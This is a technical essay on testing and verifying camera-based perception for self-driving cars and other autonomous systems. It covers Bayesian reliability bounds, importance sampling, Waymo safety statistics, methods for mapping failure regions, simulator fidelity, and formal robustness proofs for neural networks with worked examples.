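After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. In the simplest version, earlier evidence counts as b extra failure-free hours, so after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t is (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). If an old version of a detector ran for 100,000 hours without failure, an engineer might credit the retrained version with 10,000 of them. That number is hard to justify, because Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are.

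The developers' record with earlier versions also provides evidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the expected probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful retrainings, this is 11/12, so the next one has about an 8 per cent chance of failing. The calculation also assumes that the retrainings are independent and equally difficult, and it requires a way to know that each one succeeded.

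Conservative Bayesian methods need only a partial prior and use the worst case for the rest. Suppose the engineer is 90 per cent sure that the retrained detector fails at most once in a million tests, and makes no claim about the other 10 per cent. After 1,000 new tests without a failure, the probability that the next test fails is at most about 1 in 25,000. In the worst case, the other 10 per cent is the probability that the detector fails about once in 1,000 tests, which is rare enough that it would have a fair chance of passing all 1,000. If the engineer is only 50 per cent sure, the limit rises to about 1 in 3,600. With no prior knowledge, the same 1,000 tests give about 1 in 1,000. Old evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but the engineer has to justify the 90 per cent.

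### Testing more often where failures are likely

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by drawing more of them from conditions in which failures are common, then correcting for this in the calculation. If μ(x) is the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test plan, the estimate is:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) × the sum of w(xᵢ) over all failed tests, where w(x) = μ(x)/q(x)

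The weight w makes a failure count for less if the test plan includes its situation more often than real use does. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the estimate is right on average. Each situation x that leads to a failure contributes q(x) × μ(x)/q(x) = μ(x), so the test plan's probability q(x) cancels out.

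Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in low sun and none in other light, and 1 per cent of encounters take place in low sun. Its overall miss rate is 1 in 100,000, so 10,000 random tests would probably contain no miss. An engineer who runs half of the 10,000 tests in low sun can expect five misses. Each miss gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 to correct for the extra low-sun tests, so the estimated miss rate is 5 × 0.02/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need 500,000 tests to produce five misses on average.

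If the detector also misses one pedestrian in 50,000 in other light, the true overall rate is about three times as high. But the 5,000 tests in other light have a 90 per cent chance of containing none of these misses, so the estimate would usually stay near 1 in 100,000. If one such miss did occur, its weight of 1.98 would raise the estimate to about 1 in 4,800. An importance-sampling estimate can therefore look stable because the test plan includes too few tests in part of the failure region.

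The zero-failure bound has the same problem. If the engineer knew that every miss happened in low sun, 3,000 failure-free tests in those conditions would be enough to support an overall failure rate below 1 in 100,000, which would usually take 300,000 tests. But the low-sun tests could not reveal a miss in other light.

Dietrich and colleagues guard against this by drawing a share α of the tests from the suspected failure region and the rest from the operational distribution, so that no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). This lets them prove an upper limit on the failure probability from a finite number of tests. But at 95 per cent confidence, their limit after n tests can't fall below about 8.6/n even if no test fails, while n ordinary random tests without a failure give a limit of 3/n. The method is more useful for measuring a failure rate than for ruling out a very rare failure. In simulations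 of a small four-rotor aircraft with a true failure rate of about 1.37 per cent, a million tests gave an upper limit of 1.38 per cent with importance sampling and 1.43 per cent without it.

Accelerated tests of this kind usually run in a simulator, and the weights correct only for how often situations occur, not for errors in the simulation. In another example, Dietrich and colleagues took a set of starting positions and speeds from which a following car should be able to avoid a collision if it brakes at 8 m/s². When they simulated the same set with braking at 3 m/s², 0.845 per cent of the starts ended in a collision. A hundred million simulated drives with the wrong braking value would give a very precise but wrong estimate of the collision rate.

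### What 271 million driverless miles can support

Kalra and Paddock based their timescales on a fleet of 100 cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now has about 4,000 and reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost the 275 million miles calculated in 2016, but that figure assumes no deaths. The news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another car. This death counts because the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault. If it is the only death in those miles, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09. Clubic's *Waymo affirme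 avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its human benchmark predicts, a 95 per cent reduction. This implies about three crashes instead of 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the true rate is unlikely to exceed 13 per cent of the benchmark. For all crashes with injuries, Waymo reports an 82 per cent reduction, or roughly 185 crashes instead of 1,026. For this larger group, the benchmark is a greater source of uncertainty than the count.

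Waymo builds that benchmark from police reports and, according to Clubic, applies a correction of 32 per cent because human drivers don't report every injury crash. Without the correction, the reduction would still exceed 70 per cent. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports that the comparison leaves out freeways, includes almost no snow and doesn't match human and Waymo driving by time of day. Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. This has less effect on the comparison for pedestrians, for whom Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes.

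An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, supports the general result on a smaller scale. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, but in Austin its overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. The institute's president, David Harkey, said that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion, as Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports.

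Waymo's miles go back to 2019, and its software has almost certainly changed many times since then. The total therefore covers a series of versions, and a fault introduced in the latest one would barely affect it. At an average of 25 mph, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. Even if one unchanged system had driven all those hours without a dangerous failure, the record would only support a failure rate below roughly 3 in 10 million per hour, which is almost 300 times the aviation target of 10^-9.

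Crash rates are also a poor measure of how often perception fails. If a camera misses a pedestrian, another sensor may detect the person, or the pedestrian may step back, and there is no crash to record. To measure the camera system's miss rate in low sun, a company would have to draw low-sun encounters at random from its driving logs, establish independently who was in front of the car, and count the misses. About 3,000 separate encounters without a miss would support a rate below 1 in 1,000 for that version of the system.

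## Why finding failures does not show where they end

Even an exact miss rate for encounters in low sun would not show at what sun height the misses begin, or whether they also depend on distance or clothing. To find out, an engineer needs a map of the failure region F, the set of combinations of conditions that lead to a miss. Researchers can map a few conditions at a time, but real scenes vary in many more ways.

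### How fast the combinations multiply

If ten factors describe a scene, including sun height, distance, walking speed, clothing and road wetness, and an engineer tries ten levels of each, there are 10^10 combinations. Testing them all would take about 317 years at one test a second. SMIRK's 280 crossing combinations were manageable because its developers varied only three factors.

Finding a failure can take far fewer tests than trying every combination. If a failure occurs only when each of k factors lies in a particular tenth of its range, the failure region fills 10^-k of the space. The other factors can take any value, so they don't make the region harder to find.

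| Factors that matter (k) | Share of the space | Random tests for a 95% chance of a hit | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | half a minute |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion | 950 years |

Random testing therefore takes only minutes to find a failure that depends on two factors, even if eight others vary at the same time. But the failed test records values for all ten factors, and the engineer doesn't know which two caused the failure.

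### What one miss shows about the edge

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian at 30 m with the sun 8° above the horizon and finds the same person with the sun at 20°. The engineer can locate the change by repeatedly halving the interval, testing first at 14°, then at 11° or 17° depending on the result. Five tests locate it to within 0.4°, but only for one distance, one coat and one road surface. To locate it for every combination of the nine other factors, with ten levels of each, the engineer would have to repeat the search a billion times, which would take about 158 years.

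Halving also assumes that the result changes only once between 8° and 20°. The detector might miss the pedestrian at 8°, find her at 11°, miss her again at 13°, where the sun lines up with a signpost, and find her at 20°. The search would then locate only one of these three edges, and the engineer would not know about the other two.

Failure regions can also consist of separate parts. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) studied an artificial problem in which failures fill two separate squares, one less likely to occur in use than the other. They gave several search strategies 90 tests each. A strategy that only refined the edges of failures it had already found tended to concentrate on one square. Its map was right for 96 per cent of the space, but its estimate of the failure probability was off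 by 94 per cent. When failures are rare, a map can be right almost everywhere and still leave out most of them. A strategy that also explored elsewhere was right for 98 per cent of the space, and its estimate was off by less than 4 per cent.

Testers can also leave out a factor that affects where failures occur. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) commanded a four-legged robot to move at different forward, sideways and turning speeds, and counted a run as a failure if the robot's actual speed differed too much from the command. Failures occurred at high forward and sideways speeds, where the robot reached the cardboard boxes marking the edge of the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. A map of the three speeds shows a failure region at high speed, but that region might shrink or disappear in a larger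 test area. Similarly, a map of failures by sun height and distance made on dry roads does not show the effect of reflections from wet roads.

### Estimating the edge with a surrogate

A surrogate is a statistical model that predicts the result of a test without running it. Moss and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which treats nearby test results as related. The relation between two points x and x′ weakens with distance as exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), where ℓ is a length they set before testing. For each untested combination of conditions, the surrogate gives a predicted failure value f̂ between 0 and 1 and a measure of the prediction's uncertainty. The predicted edge of the failure region is where f̂ = 0.5.

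Each round adds three tests, after which the algorithm refits the surrogate to all the results so far:

- The first test goes where the surrogate is most uncertain, so that the search doesn't overlook separate regions.
- The second goes near the predicted edge, where f̂(1 − f̂) is largest. This product is 0.25 at f̂ = 0.5 but only 0.09 at f̂ = 0.1 or 0.9.
- The third is a random draw from the predicted failure region, with common conditions more likely than rare ones.

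Early on, the first two choices also favour common conditions, but this preference fades over the rounds, so the search eventually refines the edges in unlikely conditions too.

Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that finds runways in images from an aircraft's forward camera. The flight simulator X-Plane produced the images. They varied the angle of descent from 1° to 7° and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A test failed if the network did not detect the runway. For the operational distribution, they assumed that descent angles cluster around 3° with a standard deviation of 0.5°, and that the system needs to detect the runway more often at short distances.

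After 333 rounds, or 999 tests, the search found 571 misses in several separate regions. Random draws from the assumed distribution would have produced about six. The team then used the surrogate to classify a fine grid of points as failures or passes, weighted each point by how often it would occur in use, and estimated a failure probability of 0.58 per cent. The estimate had settled after just over 400 tests.

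On three artificial problems with known edges, the surrogate classified at least 99.8 per cent of the space correctly after 999 tests, so the method can work very well with two factors. But nobody knows the true edge for the runway detector. The 0.58 per cent applies only to simulated images and, as the paper emphasises, depends heavily on the assumed descent angles. Moss and colleagues suggest flying a representative set of safe approaches and comparing the network's outputs with those from the simulator.

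They name weather, time of day, roll angle and different airports as factors that future maps could include. Each would require more computation. Fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of tests, so fitting ten times as many tests takes a thousand times as long. The grid had 500 points for each of two factors, or 250,000 in all, and a grid that fine for ten factors would have about 10^27 points. Other sampling schemes can replace the grid, but the surrogate would still depend on ℓ, which determines how far it extends each result to untested conditions. If a failure region is narrow enough to fit between the tests, the surrogate will predict a pass there.

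### Pairs of inputs on either side of the edge

Another way to locate an edge is to look for a pair of very similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, built DeepJanus, a tool that collects such pairs. They tested it on a network that reads handwritten digits and on a camera-based network that steers a simulated car.

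For the car, each input is a road whose shape depends on ten control points, or about 20 coordinates. The weather is always clear and the road always has two lanes between grass verges. The search starts from roads on which the car stays in its lane. It copies a road, shifts a control point in one copy, and gives each road a score:

score = half the lane width − the car's largest distance from the lane centre

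The score is negative if the car leaves the lane. If the two scores in a pair have opposite signs, one road passes and the other fails, so the edge lies between them. The algorithm stores this pair if it differs enough from those already stored. If it is too similar to a stored pair, the algorithm keeps only the pair whose two roads are more alike. Without a reward for variety, early versions of the search covered only a tiny part of the edge.

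Riccio and Tonella then asked whether the system should have been able to handle the inputs it failed on. A failure on a road that bends more sharply than American design guidelines allow doesn't count against the car. They compared two versions of the steering network, one trained on a single wavy road and the other on a set that included 30 more varied roads. Nearly all the roads where the better-trained version failed broke the guidelines, while many of the roads where the other version failed were acceptable.

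The result for digits was less reassuring. The better of two classifiers was right on 99.1 per cent of ordinary test images. Riccio and Tonella showed people 90 images that DeepJanus had altered until this classifier got them wrong, and people still recognised the intended digit in 69 of them. An accurate classifier can therefore fail on images that people easily recognise.

Riccio and Tonella compare versions by the average distance between the inputs at the edge and a simple reference input, such as a straight road. A larger average is better, but the average can be large even if the system fails on one road that is almost straight. Like other guided searches, their search does not give a probability of failure. The pairs also mark only individual points on the edge, so an engineer has to guess how the edge runs between them.

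### Maps, groups and rules that people can read

An engineer who wants to fix a detector or restrict its use needs to describe a failure region in words. Feature maps, slice discovery and rule extraction all aim to produce such descriptions, and researchers have used each on image-processing networks.

A feature map sorts test inputs by properties that people understand. The tool DeepHyperion, for instance, can arrange roads in a grid by how sharply they bend and how often they change direction. In each cell, it keeps the road that came closest to causing a failure. A failing cell contains at least one road on which the car left its lane, but other roads there may cause no failure. If a cell is marked as passing, the search found no failure there, but one may still exist.

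Slice discovery starts with labelled images and needs no simulator. Domino, one such method, converts each image into a list of numbers that reflects its content, then groups images that are similar in both content and errors. It uses a model trained on images and captions to suggest a description for each group, such as "pedestrians beside signposts".

Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians overall, but slice discovery finds a group, pedestrians beside signposts, in which it misses 12 of 40. The miss rate for the group is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 17 to 47 per cent. This interval understates the uncertainty, because the method chose the group for its many errors. An engineer should collect fresh images of pedestrians beside signposts and measure the rate again. If it stays high, the signposts may still not be the cause, since most of these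 images might come from one poorly lit street. Slice discovery also can't find a kind of failure that the image collection doesn't contain.

Rule extraction uses the simulator again. One tool, SEDE, takes a group of similar failures and searches for simulator settings that produce more images like them, including some that the perception system handles correctly. A rule-learning algorithm then looks for conditions that separate the failures from the passes, such as "sun below 12° and distance above 25 m". Such a rule predicts where the system will fail, and an engineer can check it with new tests on both sides of each limit.

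Rules of this form set a lower or upper limit on each factor, so they describe boxes, and failures may not fill a box. Suppose a detector handles any one difficulty but fails when several add up. If each factor runs from 0 (hardest) to 1 (easiest), and the detector fails when the sum is below 1, the failures fill half the space with two factors, a sixth with three and about one part in 3.6 million with ten. Yet the smallest box that contains them all is the whole space, because failures occur at almost every value of each factor. Many small boxes would fit better, but they would be harder to read and need more tests to check.

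### Enclosing failures in a polytope

A polytope is a region with flat faces that can slant, so it can follow the edge in this example exactly. Dietrich and colleagues build one around the predicted failures before applying the importance sampling described in the previous section. They train a Gaussian process on passes and failures and choose most new tests near the predicted edge, with an occasional random test in case failures occur elsewhere. They then take the smallest polytope without dents that encloses the predicted failure region. If failures form two separate clusters, this shape also includes the safe conditions between them, so they suggest using a separate polytope for each cluster.

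The paper's two examples are the braking car and the four-rotor aircraft, and neither involves a camera or a vision network. The aircraft's starting state consists of 12 numbers, but its requirement concerns only its height, so the team drew the failure region in the two dimensions related to height. Some failures lay outside the polytope because the Gaussian process's estimate of the edge was wrong.

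The statistical limit on the aircraft's failure probability remains valid despite these omissions because it relies on the weighted test results, and 85 per cent of the tests came from the full operational distribution rather than from the polytope. But the limit covers the total failure probability and doesn't guarantee that the polytope contains every failure, or any particular share of them.

An engineer could get a separate guarantee for the conditions outside the polytope. Suppose the polytope encloses all known misses of a pedestrian detector, and the engineer excludes the conditions inside it from the ODD. If random tests from the remaining conditions produced no misses, they would put an upper limit on the miss rate there. The polytope can be too large for this use, but the system would then be barred from some safe conditions. The tests would still not show where any remaining misses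 lie.

### Choosing expensive tests with the help of cheap ones

A simulator can run thousands of tests for the price of one on a real road, but its failures may not be real. Parashar and colleagues use the cheap system to decide what to test on the expensive one. Their method begins with a few random tests on the expensive system and trains a surrogate on the results. To predict the risk in a new scene, it looks at similar scenes and combines both sources:

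risk = average surrogate prediction + β × (average simulated score in extra scenes − average simulated score in the scenes with surrogate predictions)

The surrogate covers only some of the similar scenes, so the second term corrects for the possibility that these were unusually easy or hard. The factor β is large if the simulated scores rise and fall with the surrogate's predictions, and close to zero if they are unrelated. The method picks a batch of scenes with high predicted risk that are spread out and unlike those already tested.

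One of their four tasks concerns perception alone. The expensive system is a vision network on real street images from the KITTI dataset, and the cheap one uses Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated copy of the same streets. The failure score depends on how well the output covers the vehicles that are actually there. Parashar and colleagues measured what each part of the method contributes:

| Version of the method | Tests that failed | Spread of the failures |
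|---|---|---|
| Complete | 24% | 0.78 |
| Without simulated results | 14% | 0.79 |
| Chooses only for variety | 11% | 0.91 |
| Ignores variety | 32% | 0.48 |

The version that ignores variety finds the most failures, but they resemble one another. The spread is an average distance between the failures found, so a high value doesn't show that the search has reached most of the failure region. The share of real failures that the trained surrogate recognises comes closer to showing this. Using the simulated results raised that share from 18 to 49 per cent, but a map based on the better surrogate would still label about half of the failures as safe.

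Methods that only look for failures can handle more factors than methods that draw an edge, as a comparison of the systems in these studies shows:

| System tested | Uses camera images | Factors varied | Tests of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway detector | yes | 2 | 999 |
| Lane-keeping car | yes | about 20 coordinates of the road | 12 pairs of roads, altered over 100 rounds |
| Robot arm that grasps a can | yes | 19 | 70 |
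| Driving planner | no | 384 | 170 |
| Four-legged robot | no | 3 | 30 |
| Four-rotor aircraft | no | 12, with 2 in the map | 1 million |

The robot arm is a useful comparison for road perception because its 19 factors include brightness, contrast, camera position and distracting objects. Visual clutter caused most of its failures. The search also found two groups of failures with the camera shifted left or right, but it did not show how far the camera could move before grasping failed.

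The planner's 384 numbers are a computed summary of recorded drives. About 32 per cent of the method's tests on the planner ended in a near-collision or worse, compared with 21 to 23 per cent of random tests. Knowing where failures end in terms of these 384 numbers would be of little use to an engineer, because no single number stands for something like rain or speed.

### How far simulated failures carry over to reality

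The most direct way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to restage simulated failures on a real road and count how many recur. That count alone can mislead because it leaves out real failures that the simulator missed. Suppose a simulator runs 100,000 scenes and reports 1,000 failures, of which 600, or 60 per cent, recur in reality. If 1 per cent of the 99,000 simulated passes fail in reality, that adds 990 failures, and the simulator has found only 600 of 1,590 real failures, or 38 per cent. The engineer therefore also has to restage a sample of the passes.

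Virtual KITTI allows a rough version of this comparison because each generated scene has a real counterpart. Simulated scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the surrogate's predictions for the real images, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match. For the planner, both systems were simulations. One replayed recorded drives, while the other used more computation and let the planner's actions change what happened next. The correlation was only about 0.15 in the regions with failures.

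These correlations limit how much the simulated results can help. In an estimate of the kind Parashar and colleagues use, even unlimited simulation can reduce the variance by at most the square of the correlation, which is 25 per cent for KITTI and about 2 per cent for the planner. The planner search found failures in 32 per cent of tests when it used the simulated results and 35 per cent when it ignored them, though the failures were less varied in the second case. A correlation of 0.5 can't be converted into a recurrence rate, and because it involves predictions rather than measured results, the true agreement could be higher or lower.

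Simulated failures can also have features that come from the simulator. Some of the collisions that Wang and colleagues' diffusion model did not reproduce looked unusual because the simulated cars steered abnormally after the crash. An engineer who treated these collisions as a separate kind of failure would be studying a fault in the simulator.

Newer simulators called world models are neural networks that generate the next camera image from the previous ones and the robot's action, so nobody has to build a virtual scene by hand. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested in *WorldFailBench* whether seven world models reproduce the edges of failure regions. They first moved, rotated or resized one object at a time in a conventional simulator and looked for pairs of neighbouring conditions where a robot's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then ran the same robot controllers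 on 60 of these pairs in each world model.

In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the world model understated the change. In one case, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced the robot's success rate from 100 per cent to zero, but two of the seven models showed a drop of only 20 points each, and four showed an improvement. For rotated objects, the models got the direction of the change right in 26 to 59 per cent of pairs, compared with 95 per cent for a second run of the conventional simulator.

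The choice of pairs explains part of this result. Zhang and colleagues picked places where the success rate changes steeply, so even a world model that reproduced the steep change but placed it a few centimetres away would score badly. That shift is still a serious error for someone who wants to know where failures end. The reference in this test was itself a simulator, so the gap between these world models and real robots could be larger or smaller.

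### What more computing power would change

Some of these obstacles come from limited computing time. A computer that ran a million tests a second would get through the 10^10 combinations of ten factors in under three hours, but twenty factors would take it more than three million years. Each factor multiplies the work by ten, so a computer a million times faster could cover six more factors in the same time. If only a few factors matter, methods that identify them can reduce the work by far more than a millionfold.

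More computation can't reveal a factor the simulator leaves out or correct how it renders glare. Engineers need real images for that, and those are expensive to collect and label.

Tests of a continuous quantity such as sun height also leave gaps, however many there are. If the detector passes at 10.0° and 10.1°, it could still fail at 10.05°. An engineer can close the gap only by assuming a limit on how quickly the behaviour can change. If the safety margin can change by at most L metres per degree of sun height, a test with a margin of m metres rules out failures within m/L degrees on either side. With a margin of 2 m and L = 0.5, one test covers 4° on either side, and eight well-placed tests with that margin cover a range of 60°.

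With ten factors, covering the whole space still takes 10^10 tests if each test covers a tenth of the range of every factor. The engineer also can't establish L from the tests alone, because the margin might change more steeply between them. A reliable value has to come from knowledge of how the system works, which for a neural network means calculating L from its weights.

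## Proofs that small pixel changes cannot alter the output

Engineers know every weight of a trained network, so they can calculate limits on its output that hold for every image in a set, instead of testing only a sample. Most published proofs of this kind cover a small set, made up of the images that result from slight changes to the pixels of one known photograph.

### Local robustness

A network f is locally robust at an image x if its output keeps a required property for every image within a distance ε of x:

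for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every position i, f(x′) has the required property

Here xᵢ is one of the image's colour values, scaled from 0 to 1. With ε = 1/255, each value may rise or fall by one step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file, independently of the others. The images x′ form the perturbation set.

For a classifier, the required property is usually that the label stays the same, but definitions differ on which label. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the true label. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, use the label the network gives to x. If the network misses a pedestrian in x, a proof under their definition can still succeed, and it would show that the network also misses the pedestrian in every slightly altered copy.

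The maximal safe radius is the largest ε for which the label stays the same, so it measures how far x is from the nearest change of label. Kwiatkowska and Zhang say that computing it exactly is intractable, but engineers can find lower and upper bounds for it. For example, a proof at 2/255 and a counterexample at 5/255 would show that the radius lies between those values.

### A proof by hand

Suppose an image has only two pixels, both with a brightness of 0.5, and ε is 0.1. The inputs x1 and x2 can then take any value from 0.4 to 0.6. A tiny network computes

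h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 + h2

where ReLU, a common building block of networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The required property is that y stays below 0.3.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound on each quantity in the network, layer by layer. Both x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 − 1 lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 0.2, and y lies between 0 and 0.4. Since 0.4 exceeds 0.3, this neither proves the property nor refutes it. The upper bound on y is too high because h1 and h2 cannot both reach 0.2 at once: h1 does so only if x2 is 0.4, and h2 only if x2 is 0.6.

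Linear relaxation keeps track of such dependencies. If the input z of a ReLU can have either sign, the method encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. For z between l and u, the upper line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, the upper line is z/2 + 0.1. Adding the upper lines for h1 and h2 cancels x2 and gives y ≤ x1 − 0.3. Since x1 is at most 0.6, y is at most 0.3. The property requires y to be below 0.3, so the relaxation only just fails to prove it.

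Branch and bound splits an undecided problem in two by picking one ReLU and treating positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases. That ReLU outputs exactly its input, z, in the positive case and 0 in the negative case, so it no longer needs a relaxation. The method then recomputes the bound and splits again wherever the bound is still too high.

| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Result |
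|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | x1 − 0.3 | 0.3 | split on h1 |
| x1 < x2 | (x1 + x2)/2 − 0.4 | 0.2 | proven |
| x1 ≥ x2 | 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 − 0.4 | 0.3 | split on h2 |
| x1 ≥ x2 and x1 + x2 < 1 | x1 − x2 | 0.2 | proven |
| x1 ≥ x2 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 2x1 − 1 | 0.2 | proven |

The three proven cases cover all possible inputs, so y never exceeds 0.2. The network reaches 0.2 whenever x1 is 0.6, so this is the true maximum.

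The same splitting can map a failure region exactly. If the property were that y stays below 0.1, it would fail on about 31 per cent of the square of possible inputs, and three straight lines would mark the edge of the failure region. With two pixels and two ReLUs, the calculation takes a few minutes by hand.

The limit L on how fast an output can change gives a quicker but cruder proof. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, and multiply these factors. In the example, both layers have a factor of √2, so L is 2. At the centre of the square y is 0, and no corner is more than about 0.141 away, so y can't exceed about 0.283, which is enough to prove the property here without any splitting. In a deep network the product can greatly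 overstate L, because the changes that one layer stretches most are seldom those that the next layer stretches most.

### Soundness, completeness and the worst case

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete, which is why some results above were undecided. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks, because once it has fixed the sign of every ReLU input, the network is linear within each case and the bound can be exact.

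*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools from an annual contest. One of them, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs, searches near the highest and lowest, and reports that a property holds if the values it has found stay within the limits. This search can miss a violation, and the tool's developer calls its verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox is essentially a falsification tool that reports a property as holding when it finds no counterexample.

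Complete methods can be extremely slow, because the inputs to K ReLUs have up to 2^K combinations of signs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The running time of every known complete method grows exponentially with network size in the worst case.

One of the competition's benchmarks uses the idea behind this result to turn logic puzzles into networks, with one input for each true-or-false variable. A condition such as "a or b or not c" can become ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. Further ReLUs rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The network then violates its specification exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that settled all such cases quickly would also solve these puzzles quickly, and nobody knows a general method that does so.

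Many practical cases are much easier than the worst case. Four tools solved all 100 of these puzzles, which have up to 100 variables. Three tools settled all 186 properties of ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, within 116 seconds each. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The ReLUs allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations of signs, but relaxation lets the tools skip most of them.

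Faster searches help only to a limited extent in the hard cases. Ren and colleagues noticed that the bound nearly always improves with each split, so their program makes several splits before checking the bound again. This cut the average time by 17 to 30 per cent on five small image classifiers. If every additional undecided ReLU doubles the work, a 30 per cent saving lets the program handle about half an additional ReLU in the same time.

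### Results on image networks in 2026

The organisers of VNN-COMP run all tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a set of inputs, a required property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for an inconclusive result, and it loses 150 points for a wrong verdict. The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN ("alpha-beta-crown"), which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. These are its results on nine image benchmarks:

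| Benchmark | Network | Numbers per image | Proven | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million parameters | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Certified training | 7 layers | 3,072 or more | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| CORA digits and photographs | 0.6–1.1 million parameters | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
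| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| YOLO object detector | much reduced YOLOv2 | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG16 | 138 million parameters | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| MetaRoom indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million parameters | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |

The unsolved instances include timeouts, program errors and inconclusive results. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances. Of the 209 it didn't solve, 206 were in the nine image benchmarks in the table.

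The benchmark designers chose many instances for their difficulty, so these numbers don't measure how often a proof succeeds for an ordinary photograph. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images for which a simple relaxation already gives a proof. For the vision transformers, they also removed images for which an attack algorithm could find a counterexample. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed four of the nine benchmarks, including these three.

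The certified-training benchmark includes results for unselected images. Certified training adjusts a network's weights to make proofs easier as well as to make the outputs correct. Before choosing 60 instances, the designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One network classified 83.5 per cent of small photographs correctly. The tool proved local robustness at ε = 2/255 for 66.0 per cent of the photographs and timed out on another 6.6 per cent. The network classified the other 11 per cent or so correctly, but the tool found counterexamples for them. At ε = 8/255, a network trained for these larger changes classified 57.2 per cent correctly and was provably robust on 35.5 per cent.

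Certified training evidently lowers accuracy. The ordinary classifier that Guérin and colleagues tested, which also sorted small photographs into ten kinds of object, was right on 93.7 per cent of them. Proofs still take a lot of computing, even for networks trained to allow them. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out, using about 35 days of computing in total.

### How the benchmarks simplify perception

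The YOLO benchmark comes closest to a pedestrian detector like SMIRK's. Its images measure 52 × 52 pixels, while SMIRK's camera delivers 133 times as many. To make verification easier, the designers replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. It computes five candidate boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, or 845 in all.

The proof must show that at least one box still predicts the object with a score above a threshold. This rules out a complete miss within the perturbation set, but allows any number of boxes for objects that aren't there. The proof also covers only the network's raw output, before duplicate boxes are removed. Closed-loop proofs address whether a missed or extra box would affect braking.

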